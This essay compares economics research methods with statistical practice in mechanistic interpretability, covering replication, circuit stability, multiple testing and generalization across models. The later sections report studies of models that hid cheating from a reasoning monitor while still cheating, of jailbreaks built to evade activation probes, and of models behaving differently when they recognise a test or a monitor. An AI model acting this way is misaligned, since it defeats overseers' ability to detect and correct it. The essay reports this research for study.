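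Unlike Brodeur and colleagues, Lang found little p-hacking and even a slight shortage of test statistics just above 1.96. He counted only the findings that authors emphasized, about three per article, while the 2020 version of *Methods Matter* counted about 32. Economists may p-hack secondary results more than main ones, or reviewers may be suspicious of a main result that barely reaches significance.

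Publishing every study would not solve the problem Lang describes, because most social programmes start only once. Nobody can look at twenty launches of the same programme and see that only one produced a significant result.

### Checking published studies

Other economists have rechecked published work directly. A study is reproducible if the original data and code produce the published numbers, robust if the result holds under other reasonable analyses of the same data, and replicable if it holds in new data.

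The Institute for Replication recruits researchers to recheck papers, partly at one-day events. It reported that more than 85% of its first 110 papers, from economics and political science, were reproducible. About a quarter had coding errors, and around 70% of the significant results remained significant when the researchers changed the analysis. The researchers could obtain the data and code for these papers, so the reproducibility rate for all papers is probably lower.

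Results are less likely to hold in new data. In 2016 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 laboratory experiments in economics and got a significant result in 11. Lang notes that his model would predict about 10, although his sample consisted mostly of other kinds of study. In April 2026 a much larger team reported on attempts to replicate findings from across the social sciences. It judged success in thirteen ways, and the success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. The team had chosen only positive findings, some of which will have been partly due to luck, so even careful original research would have shown some decline.

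Some researchers hope that AI can speed up this checking. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found that teams assisted by AI assessed reproducibility better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams working without AI.

### Plans, registries and data rules

Economists have also tried to prevent selective reporting by recording their studies and planned analyses in advance. A pre-analysis plan states the hypotheses, outcomes and statistical methods before the researcher sees the results. A registry keeps a record of each trial, even if its result is dull. The American Economic Association opened one for randomized trials in 2013. In *Making economics transparent and reproducible*, an interview the association published in 2018, the economist Ted Miguel says that his doctoral students now routinely write pre-analysis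 plans, but that many economists still regard a null result as "the kiss of death for publication".

Miguel had seen the value of a plan in his own research. With Katherine Casey and Rachel Glennerster, he evaluated an aid programme in Sierra Leone that aimed to make village institutions more democratic. Following their plan, they found no lasting effect on those institutions. Their 2012 paper showed that by picking among their many outcomes, they could have reported either that the programme strengthened the institutions or that it weakened them.

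Registration alone seems to do little. Abel Brodeur and colleagues compared nearly 16,000 test statistics in 2024 and found about as much bunching in registered trials as in unregistered ones, but less in trials with a detailed pre-analysis plan. The plans may not have caused the difference, since careful researchers may be more willing to write them. Plans are also harder to enforce for natural experiments, because the data often exist before the study begins and nobody can tell whether the researcher has already looked at them.

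The evidence on data and code rules is clearer. In 2024 Miloš Fišar and colleagues checked nearly 500 articles in *Management Science*, a business journal that in 2019 began requiring authors to share their data and code. Before the rule, only 12% of articles came with them, and the team could reproduce 55% of those. After the rule, the team could reproduce 68% of all articles, and more than 95% of those for which it had the necessary data and software. Miguel had warned of the remaining obstacle in the AEA interview: more and more economists use private data they may not share.

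### Where the uncertainty in a network comes from

When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by an average of 3.68, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.15. Rerunning the same 1,000 prompt pairs will give 3.68 again. The interval reflects how much the average might change with a different 1,000 pairs from the same source. Halving the interval would take 4,000 pairs and a few more seconds of computing, whereas Card and Krueger would have needed about four times as many restaurants to halve their standard error.

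The interval does not include uncertainty from the researcher's other decisions, such as how to corrupt the prompts or which outcome to measure. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied both kinds of uncertainty. They measured the effect of each edge between components in GPT-2 small, separately for each prompt pair. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the average effect. With attribution patching, the fast approximation, it often exceeded the average.

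Some of this variation is real, since an edge can matter more in some sentences than in others, as a training programme can help some people more than others. It also averages out. If the standard deviation is half the average effect, the standard error over 200 prompts is

0.5 / √200 ≈ 0.035

or 3.5% of the effect. But a circuit is a list of edges, and each edge is either on the list or off it. A tiny change in the average can add or remove an edge near the cut-off.

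To see how much the lists change, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, a standard way of imitating new samples. They drew prompts at random from the original dataset, allowing repeats, until they had a new dataset. They did this 100 times and searched for a circuit each time using a version of attribution patching. They then compared every pair of circuits with the Jaccard index:

overlap = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in either circuit)

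Two 20-edge circuits that share 14 edges contain 26 distinct edges, so their overlap is 14 / 26 = 0.54. The average overlap across three tasks and three models was 0.561. The circuits also gave a different answer from the full network on 44% of prompts.

Overlap was higher when the researchers generated new datasets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799). They conclude that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual edges. It is odd that redrawing the same prompts changed the circuits more than generating new ones did. The figures are not fully comparable, because the paraphrasing figure leaves out the subject-verb task.

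The search settings mattered even more. In a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the task of choosing a later year. Both circuits disagreed with the full network on about 20% of prompts, but they shared only three edges. Some circuits for the indirect object task overlapped just as little, but this is weaker evidence because the search had mostly failed to find a working circuit. Those circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full network on at least 69% of prompts.

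Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers report the average overlap from at least 100 resamples, and tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The overlap index counts every edge equally, so a circuit could score poorly even if its most important edges never changed. All the circuits in the study came from fast approximations, so the results don't show that a circuit found by exact patching, such as Wang and colleagues' 26 heads, is equally unstable. Still, any method that ends with a cut-off will be somewhat unstable in which borderline components it includes.

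### Error bounds that allow early stopping

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the researcher decided in advance how many prompts to test. But she may check the results after every batch and stop when they seem convincing. If there is no effect and she checks after each of ten equal batches, her chance of finding a significant result at some point is about 19% instead of 5%.

In July 2026, Amir Asiaee proposed a remedy in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. The researcher begins by stating the quantity she wants to measure as an average over a specified population of prompts and interventions. Each test must give a score between 0 and 1. For activation patching, the score is the share of the behaviour that the patch restores:

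score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. A patch that restores 2 of the 7 points between the corrupted and clean runs, as in the earlier example, scores 2 / 7 = 0.29.

If she fixes the number of tests n in advance, the average score will be within

√(ln(2 / δ) / 2n)

of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. For 2,000 tests and a 5% risk of error (δ = 0.05), that is 0.030.

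If she wants to check the results at any time, she can divide the 5% (δ) among all the points where she might stop. The nth test gets a share of 6δ / (π²n²), and the shares add up to exactly δ over an unlimited number of tests. The error bound after 2,000 tests grows to 0.070, but it holds no matter when or why she stops.

This bound is wider than necessary when the scores are all similar, so the paper also uses a method based on betting. For each possible value m of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the scores will differ from m. After each score, the program multiplies the gambler's money by

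1 + λ × (score − m)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the score arrives. If m really is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore rule out any value of m for which it does.

Suppose a set of heads scores 0.97 on every test and a researcher wants to show that its true average is above 0.90. With λ = 0.5, the gambler betting against 0.90 starts with 1 unit, multiplies his money by 1.035 on each test, and reaches 20 units after 88 tests. Gamblers betting against lower values reach 20 units sooner. In the paper's experiment, a set of 13 heads with an average score of 0.972 passed this test after 102 prompts, compared with 1,875 for the simpler bound.

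She may also want to run more tests on interventions that seem likely to fail. Suppose there are ten equally common types of intervention, and she suspects one of them is likely to fail. She draws 70% of her tests from the original mix and 30% from the suspect type, so that type makes up 37% of the tests instead of 10%. To correct for this, she multiplies its scores by 0.10 / 0.37 = 0.27 and all other scores by 0.10 / 0.07 = 1.43. The average still describes the original mix, and she can adjust the bounds for the weights. In one experiment, this method was better at finding failures but took about twice as many tests to confirm a high score.

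The paper also reports simulations with 500 runs in each setting. Across settings, the betting intervals contained the true value in 93% to 100% of runs. The lowest figure is slightly below the main experiments' 95% target, but chance could explain the difference.

A certified score can still be easy to misread. In the indirect object task, the three name mover heads alone restored 96.4% of the behaviour, almost as much as all 13 heads. That does not make them a complete circuit, because copying their clean activations into the corrupted run also copies what all the earlier heads computed. The score also depends on the choice of interventions. For one simplified version of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, agreement with the original was 98.4% when the tests swapped each unit with probability 0.1, but 55.9% when the probability was 0.5. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* acknowledges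 that its bounds address estimation but do not solve identification.

### Testing thousands of components at once

Searching through many components creates a further risk. If none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small affected a task, a researcher who tested each at the 5% level would still expect

144 × 0.05 ≈ 7

significant heads. If she tested all 10,296 pairs for interactions and there were none, she would expect about 515 significant pairs. She could easily write a plausible story about the strongest few.

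The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Each head then needs a p-value below 0.05 / 144 = 0.00035, which raises the required t-statistic from 1.96 to about 3.6. For pairs of heads, the threshold is 0.0000049 and the required t-statistic is about 4.6. The chance of even one false finding in the whole search is then at most 5%.

This correction takes little compute in a network. In the betting example, correcting for 144 claims raises the amount the gambler needs from 20 units to 2,880, which takes 232 tests instead of 88. Correcting for 10,296 claims, one for each pair, takes 356 tests. Testing every pair that many times would take about an hour at 1,000 runs a second.

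Bonferroni's correction is strict, and a researcher who only wants a shortlist may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those she reports. The usual method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than

(its position in the list / number of tests) × 0.05

She then reports that result and everything above it. With 144 heads, the tenth smallest p-value would have to be at most 0.0035.

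A held-out test also guards against choices that no correction formula accounts for, such as trying several prompt formats before settling on one. The researcher sets aside 500 of her 1,000 prompts and explores only with the other 500. Suppose again that no head has any effect, and that 7 of the 144 look significant in the first half. Their estimates there will average about 2.3 standard errors from zero, purely by chance. In the second half they will scatter around zero, and on average only 0.35 of the 7 will pass at the 5% level. For pairs of heads, about 26 of the 515 that looked significant in the first half would pass again, so she still needs to correct for the size of the shortlist. She can use the second half only once, because it is no longer held out if she changes the analysis after seeing it.

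An effect of exactly zero is also a poor null hypothesis for networks. Almost every head changes the logit difference by a tiny amount, so with enough prompts nearly all 144 effects would differ significantly from zero. Researchers learn more by deciding beforehand how large an effect would matter, say 0.1 logits, and testing whether the head's effect exceeds that.

The case for registration is also weaker when experiments are quick to rerun. A researcher who can choose among three kinds of ablation, two outcome measures and five sets of prompts has 30 versions of an experiment. If the versions are independent and there is no effect, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or 79%. The researcher could run all 30 in a few hours and then register the best one. Reporting all 30 results would be more convincing. When the model and the program that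 generates the prompts are public, a reviewer can also draw new prompts after the paper is finished and rerun the test, which a reviewer of a minimum wage study can't do.

### Replicating AI safety papers

Few researchers have taken up that opportunity systematically. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a 2026 proposal for a team that would replicate AI safety research, claims that nobody had yet made an organized effort to verify such papers. The team would rebuild each experiment from its written description, then check whether the result passes a statistical test, beats a proper baseline and holds in more than one family of models. The proposal predicts that most papers will hold up with at most two very minor problems.

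The idea followed a post by LessWrong forum user zroe1, who reported that one unnamed paper was mostly false. A researcher replied that many papers "only sort of replicate", and that whether this is a problem depends on what each paper claimed.

Scott Emmons and colleagues found that models often follow a simple hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning, but have to write the calculation down when the hint requires one. Arav Dhoot followed up his own replication of this finding as part of the Second Look Fellowship, a replication programme held in summer 2026. He found the same pattern in eleven models. The fellows also found incomplete code and settings that differed from those in the published papers. Data and code rules in economics are meant to catch such faults.

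Other replication attempts have given less support to the original claims. *Replication of Koorndijk (2025)* re-examined a model that behaved differently when its prompt suggested that someone was monitoring it. The results were better explained by a learned association with particular words than by strategic deception. Anthropic had reported that Claude can detect when someone has inserted a concept into its activations. Another researcher tested Llama-3.1-405B for the same ability and found no sign of it in 400 trials. That limits how widely the claim applies, but doesn't refute it for Claude.

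These cases do not give a replication rate comparable to the 49.3% from the social sciences, because the proposal favours influential papers that seem unlikely to hold up, and individual volunteers choose whatever interests them.

In the comments on *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, one reader questions whether a dedicated replication team is needed, since a finding that becomes important enough attracts critics anyway. The reader points to METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, whose widely cited graph has drawn plenty of criticism. Another commenter thinks AI companies probably replicate a technique internally before they adopt it. The author replies that outsiders never see such checks, and that it is better to find a mistake before other researchers build on it.

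The objection has some support. When Anthropic published a report in 2026 on whether Claude has something like a conscious workspace, it invited commentaries from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, one of which included an independent replication of some findings on a model with public weights. When asked for a paper that an early replication would have helped, the proposal's author named a Redwood Research study whose authors had already admitted that parts of their write-up were misleading. But attention usually goes to results that are already famous, and errors in a less famous paper can still mislead the few researchers who build on it. Rerunning such a paper may take a few days and a modest computing budget, so catching even an occasional serious error could justify the time and money.

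## Applying results beyond the cases tested

Even a result that replicates may not hold under the conditions where people want to use it. A mayor who reads about the bookkeeping lottery wants to know whether the course would raise earnings in her town. Similarly, an engineer wants to know whether the model his company sells has a circuit like the one found in GPT-2 small.

### Why a good trial may not predict the next one

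In 2018 the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued that a randomized trial cannot show on its own whether a treatment will work elsewhere. A trial can show that the treatment helped some of the people in it. The claim that it will help other people needs separate evidence, as *Randomised trials in context* explains in a summary of Cartwright's work. Randomly assigning people to treatments doesn't make them typical of anyone outside the trial. For that, researchers would have to choose participants at random from the population they care about. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* calls this virtually impossible in medicine, where patients join a trial as they arrive at the clinic.

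Deaton and Cartwright stress that a cause usually works only alongside other conditions, which they call support factors. Leaving the television on can burn down a house, but only under certain conditions, such as faulty wiring. Cartwright has often cited a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that advised mothers and gave extra food to malnourished children. Malnutrition fell there, but a similar programme in Bangladesh achieved little. One explanation is that in many Bangladeshi households men bought the food and mothers-in-law decided who ate it, so advising mothers changed less.

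The most direct way to check whether a result holds elsewhere is to repeat the trial in several places. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues did this in six countries with a programme that gave very poor households livestock or another asset, along with training and temporary support. In 2015 they reported that the benefits exceeded the costs in every country but Honduras, where many households had received chickens that died of disease.

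For most programmes, researchers have to compare studies that nobody planned as a set. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, compared 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of programme, 474 of them randomized, and found that the effects of similar programmes differed widely. In an early version of the paper, a significant positive result was followed by an insignificant one 61% of the time, though this figure exaggerates the problem because a small study can easily miss a real effect. Programmes run by governments also had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after Vivalt allowed for sample size. Tessa Bold and colleagues tested this difference directly in Kenya, where hiring extra teachers on short contracts raised test scores when a charity ran the scheme but had no effect when the government did.

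To measure how much effects really differ, researchers have to separate real differences from chance:

variance of the estimates = variance of the true effects + variance from sampling

In 2019 Rachael Meager analyzed together the results of seven randomized trials of microcredit, which offers small loans to poor households. She estimated that about 60% of the variation in results between sites was sampling noise. The loans' effects therefore differed less between sites than the separate results suggested, and at most sites the loans probably had little effect on average.

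A pooled analysis like Meager's can also predict the effect in a new place. Suppose the bookkeeping course raises earnings by 600 on average across many towns, with a standard error of 100, and the true effect varies between towns with a standard deviation of 400. The average is probably between about 400 and 800. For one new town the range is

600 ± 1.96 × √(400² + 100²)

or about −200 to 1,400. The mayor needs this wider range, and even that assumes her town resembles a random draw from the same group.

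### When a policy changes the conditions it was tested under

The results of a small trial may also not hold for a large programme, even in the same place. After the Tennessee experiment found that small classes raise achievement, California began shrinking classes statewide in 1996. Schools suddenly needed thousands more teachers. Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin found that smaller classes helped, but that hiring inexperienced and uncertified teachers offset part of the gain.

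Expanding a programme can also change prices. Training 50 bookkeepers will hardly affect what bookkeepers earn, but training 5,000 could push down pay for the trainees and for everyone already in the job. In 1998 James Heckman, Lance Lochner and Christopher Taber used a structural model to study a $500 cut in college tuition. The cut raised enrolment by about 5% with wages held fixed, but by only about half a percent when graduates' wages could fall as more people graduated.

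Economists can measure some of these effects by randomizing at two levels. Bruno Crépon and colleagues did this in France with a programme that helped young graduates find work. They randomly chose what share of the jobseekers in each of 235 local labour markets would be offered help, from none to all, and then randomly chose which jobseekers would get the offers. People without an offer did worse in markets where many others had one, so some of the programme's apparent benefit had come from moving jobs from one jobseeker to another.

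In 1976 the macroeconomist Robert Lucas made a more general objection. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a relationship in past data may not survive a change of policy. Suppose that

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in percent. As long as people expect inflation of 2%, a year with 4% inflation has 4% unemployment. A government that sees this pattern might raise inflation to 6% for good, hoping for 3% unemployment. But once people expect 6%, unemployment goes back to 5%. The equation was right all along, and the government went wrong by treating expectations as fixed. Lucas concluded that economists should model how people make decisions, which is one reason so many macroeconomists turned to theory.

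### Conditions for carrying a result over

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when a result from one population determines the effect in another, a property they call transportability. In the simplest case, the two populations differ only in how many people belong to each group:

effect in the new town = sum over groups of (effect in that group × its share of the new town)

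Suppose the course raises earnings by 1,000 for people under 40 and by 200 for older people. In a town split evenly between the two groups, the average gain is 600. In a town where only 20% are under 40, the average gain is 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 200 = 360.

This works only if the trial included both groups and the towns differ in nothing else that changes the effect. In Pearl and Bareinboim's method, the researcher draws a diagram of which variables influence which and marks every variable that may work differently in the two places. Their rules then show whether the available data determine the answer and, if so, give the formula for calculating it.

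The diagram matters because adjusting for a difference between two populations can introduce an error. Suppose a course helps younger people more, and two towns have the same mix of ages. The second town teaches typing in school, so more of its residents type fast. In the first town, fast typists are mostly young, so they gain more from the course. Someone who reweighted the first town's results to match the second town's typing speeds would predict a larger effect in the second town, even though its residents are no younger and would gain no more.

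Researchers have used these methods to test whether residents' characteristics explain why the same housing voucher had different effects in different cities, according to *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*. The methods address Deaton and Cartwright's objection by making the extra assumptions explicit, but researchers still have to know enough about both places to draw the diagram.

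### One trained model is a sample of one

Two networks with the same design and the same training data can still differ inside. Developers set the starting weights at random, using a number called a seed, and a different seed leads to different final weights. A thousand prompts can measure a head's effect in one network precisely and still give little information about other networks. If a researcher tests M models with n prompts each, the uncertainty about models in general is

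(standard error)² = (variance between models) / M + (variance between prompts) / (M × n)

Suppose the effect of a certain type of head varies with a standard deviation of 1 between models and 2 between prompts. Testing one model on 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 1.0. Testing ten models on 100 prompts each takes the same number of runs and gives a standard error of 0.32.

The main expense is training the ten models. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. It put the cost of 25 seeds at about $10 million, and its developers trained one copy of each model instead. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. Most circuit research still examines a single model, often at a single point in training, a practice that *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) criticizes.

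In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) notes that companies and laboratories train models for their own purposes, not to represent all possible models. More seeds would therefore not make the models a random sample. Trott also distinguishes several possible meanings of "the same circuit". Two circuits may do the same job, sit in similar layers, form at the same stage of training, or connect to other parts in the same way.

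Trott compared nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, looking for heads that attend to the previous token. These heads formed after about 2 billion tokens of training in nearly every run, but in different layers. He measured only where the heads attended and did not ablate them, so the study does not show that they do the same job.

### What stays the same after retraining

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 small model designs repeatedly, most of them 50 times. They matched each head to the one with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of every other copy. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. In the deeper layers, the heads that were hardest to match tended to matter more than their neighbours. Weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small,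 made the copies more alike.

Two attention heads will also match well if both attend mainly to the first token, whatever else they do. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, reports that between 43% and 78% of heads in models with about a billion parameters attend this way.

Other researchers have looked for agreement in the information that networks carry. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three small transformers on sequences of four symbols in which each symbol depended on the one before. Their weights had almost nothing in common. In each network he found a three-dimensional part of the activations that was necessary and sufficient for the task. These parts pointed in nearly unrelated directions, but their contents correlated at about 0.99 once he aligned them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) likewise found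 that features of networks trained from different random seeds match only after a rotation.

Some of this agreement follows from the task. The probabilities of four symbols add up to one, so three numbers describe them, and any network that predicts well must represent roughly those three numbers. Schiffman also found that one direction controls whether verbs are singular or plural in six language models from four families, but a distinction with two values may need only one direction. His result for indirect object identification is better evidence that the models share a method. He found two stages of processing in each model, and a rule linking the stages in one family also worked in others.

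Different training runs can also produce different algorithms, so two networks could sort short lists equally well and behave differently on long ones. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) gives an example, and mentions earlier work in which results on counting and addition varied greatly between seeds.

### Larger models and other families

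Early research suggested that circuit findings carry over between model sizes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion training tokens at every size, and larger models used more components but broadly the same algorithm. Copy suppression heads, which had worked against the right name in GPT-2 small, helped the Pythia models by suppressing the wrong one. The Pythia models share a design and training data, so agreement between them is weak evidence about other model families.

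Xu compared three models of about a billion parameters from different training projects, picked heads by where they attend, and ablated them. The table shows how the share of indirect object prompts with the right name as the top prediction changed, in percentage points:

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
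| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |

A different type of head mattered most in each model. Across four tasks, no two of the twelve task-model combinations shared both the same most important head type and a similar effect size.

The results agree more than this summary implies. Ablating the S-inhibition heads did about equal damage in Pythia and OLMo. In OLMoE it didn't change the top prediction, but it cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. So these heads contribute in all three models, though to different degrees. One reason for caution is that Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name in only 57% of prompts, while Wang and colleagues found 99.3%, so Xu's set-up differs from theirs in some way.

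Two smaller comparisons also found similar components at different layers in different models. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found that two models for writing code had circuits for the same concepts, but one did most of this processing around layers 17 to 19 and the other at layers 6 and 7. In *Beyond Patching* (2026), tasks fell into nearly the same groups in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, but the shared heads were in later layers in Pythia. Ablating those heads did not clearly have a larger effect than ablating random ones. An engineer looking for a known mechanism in a new model should therefore search for it by its function and not expect to find it in the same layers.

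### New prompts

A circuit may fail on new prompts even in the model where researchers found it. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote several versions of each of four tasks, found a circuit for each version, and tested it on the others. They counted a circuit as failing on another version if it did worse than that version's own circuit by more than chance would explain. Of 136 pairs of versions, both circuits worked on the other version in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

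One task accounts for 101 of these pairs. Its prompts list objects in boxes and then ask what one box contains. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the circuit for questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions but only 27% on questions about the eighth. Few pairs carried over both ways in the indirect object task either (3 of 21), but every pair did in the task of completing a repeated sequence.

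Rai and colleagues also mixed box questions with addition problems and searched for one circuit. It recovered 92% of performance on addition and 70% on box questions, yet a circuit found using only addition problems scored below zero on box questions. The mixed circuit had combined parts of two mechanisms. A high score over a varied set of prompts therefore doesn't show that the model handles them all the same way.

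Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and infer different mechanisms from different circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on a simple copying task, using common tokens in some prompts and rare ones in others. They found 75 circuits in five Pythia models, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections that appeared only in the rare-token circuits also helped with common tokens. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits did at least 99% as well as a whole circuit. As in the tiny XOR networks, several circuits were valid, and the search had picked among them. The same tests did detect a difference in networks that Makou and colleagues had trained to use two separate rules.

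Comparing lists of components can therefore overstate differences, but it can also overstate agreement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks in five models. For a typical task, 89% of the heads and MLPs in one example's circuit also appeared in the circuits of at least half the other examples. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second search method, the difference was 5.4 points. Many of the recurring components were MLPs that matter for almost everything. Anyone who finds the same components in two settings should check whether an unrelated task uses them too.

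### Networks that change after the measurement

A network with frozen weights doesn't change in response to what researchers learn about it, but if its developers train it further, something like Lucas's problem returns. Tigges and colleagues found that heads took over functions from one another during training while the algorithm for the indirect object task stayed much the same, and that some circuits changed considerably even late in training. In 2024, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues found that a circuit for tracking objects in a 7-billion-parameter model persisted through several kinds of fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). A claim about a network's algorithm may stay true longer than a list of the heads that carry it out, but researchers have to check it again after each round of training.

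The problem is worse when developers train on the measurement. Suppose a probe detects dishonest answers. If developers penalize every answer the probe flags, the model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest, or by storing the same information where the probe can't detect it. In both cases the probe would stop flagging answers, and the training would appear to have worked. Economists know this as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control.

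In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and whose written reasoning often revealed it. They used a second model to read the reasoning and penalized any sign of an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the reasoning no longer mentioned cheating, but the model continued to cheat. Probes that read a model's activations can be evaded too. In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues took a probe that had caught every ordinary jailbreak and designed jailbreaks it never caught, 90% of which still worked. Developers can keep one measurement out of training as a check, much as a researcher holds back half of her prompts.

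A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that the rate at which a model's written reasoning identified tests as tests rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. These figures count only what the model wrote down. The researchers also edited the reasoning and found evidence that models misbehaved less when they believed they were being tested. Models may therefore behave better in such tests than in use.

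People in economic trials usually know they are in one too, and economists can't remove that knowledge, but researchers with access to a model's activations can try to suppress its recognition of a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it suppressed activations associated with recognizing a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became somewhat more common. This is one of the clearest uses of easy intervention, but it works only if researchers have found the right activations and don't disturb the model in other ways.

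### What a claim about models in general would have to report

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the conditions under which their conclusions will transfer. A researcher might claim, for example, that language models use S-inhibition heads to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. She would have to say which models she means and how she chose the ones she tested. She would also have to fix her definition of an S-inhibition head in advance, so that she can't apply the label to whatever she finds. Finally, she would have to report every model she tested, including those where the heads had no effect.

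She should give the effect for each type of prompt separately. If ablating the heads lowers the logit difference by 2 on prompts with two names and by 0.5 on prompts with three, a reader whose prompts are 80% three-name can expect a fall of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. This calculation uses Pearl and Bareinboim's formula and depends on the same assumption that nothing else relevant has changed. She should also say which versions of each model she tested and whether anyone had trained them on the measurement.

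The number of models tested limits how widely a result can be applied. If a researcher draws ten models at random from a population and finds the mechanism in all ten, she can be 95% confident only that at least 74% of the population has it, because 0.74<sup>10</sup> is about 0.05. To conclude with the same confidence that at least 95% of the population has it, she would need to find it in all of 59 models. Ten Pythia models trained from different random seeds would be ten draws from the possible Pythia training runs, but they would cover only one model family.

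## Studying training and use, where intervention is expensive

Patching takes a network's trained weights as given. It can show which heads help GPT-2 small choose "Mary", but not which training documents led the model to do so, or whether programmers work faster with a chatbot's help. To test the effect of the documents by experiment, a researcher has to train a model again, and to test the chatbot's effect she has to recruit programmers and wait for them to do their work.

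### What a second training run costs

A model uses each of its parameters (its weights) about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, so running it takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass that takes about twice as many operations again, so the usual estimate for training is 6. Compare training a model of 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens with rerunning it once on a 20-token prompt:

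training = 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> × (2 × 10<sup>10</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations

rerun = 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 20 = 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations

One training run takes as much computing as 3 billion reruns, enough for 35 days of patching at 1,000 reruns a second. The ratio depends only on the amount of text, not on the size of the model. For the Pythia models, which trained on about 300 billion tokens, the ratio is 45 billion.

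Researchers therefore often train each version of a model only once. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on distributed training, uses one random seed per set-up, citing the cost of repeated runs. It mentions a related study that trained small models with four seeds and found that their loss, a measure of how badly they predict new text, had a standard deviation of at most 0.011. If other training runs vary that much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.011 ≈ 0.016. One method's loss would then have to be about 0.03 lower than another's before chance became an unlikely explanation.

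But a single training run also contains variation that researchers can use. The model sees some text earlier than the rest, and some words get into its vocabulary while others narrowly miss the cutoff. Two papers led by Pietro Lesci treat this variation much as economists treat natural experiments.

### The order of the training data

Suppose a publisher wants to know how much training on its articles helped a model predict them. A model can continue many passages it has never seen, just as anyone can continue "2, 4, 6, 8", so checking whether it can continue an article isn't enough. Some researchers have trained many models with and without a given passage and averaged the results. This takes a lot of compute, and the average describes models of that design in general, not the one the publisher is worried about.

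Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, estimated the effect from a single training run using difference-in-differences. Pythia's developers shuffled the training text and saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps. The treated group is a set of passages that the model trained on between two saved copies, and the untreated group is a set of passages held out of training. The outcome is the log-probability the model gives to a passage, where a number closer to zero means a better prediction. With made-up figures:

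| | Earlier copy | Later copy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages the model trained on in between | −5,100 | −5,040 | +60 |
| Held-out passages | −5,120 | −5,080 | +40 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +20 |

The model also improves on the held-out passages, because it is getting better at predicting text in general. The remaining 20 comes from training on the passages themselves, which Lesci and colleagues call memorization.

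The method assumes parallel trends, as Card and Krueger did for two states, but here the assumption is likely to hold because the training data was shuffled. The held-out passages are never used for training, so the method also avoids the problem that made helpful tutoring look harmful when towns adopted it at different times. The method also assumes that training on a passage has no effect before it happens. An earlier copy of the same passage would distort the measurement, so the study used models trained on data with duplicates removed.

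The design would be much weaker if the model's developers had sorted the text, for example by saving textbooks for the end. A mixed set of held-out passages might then improve at a different rate from the textbooks.

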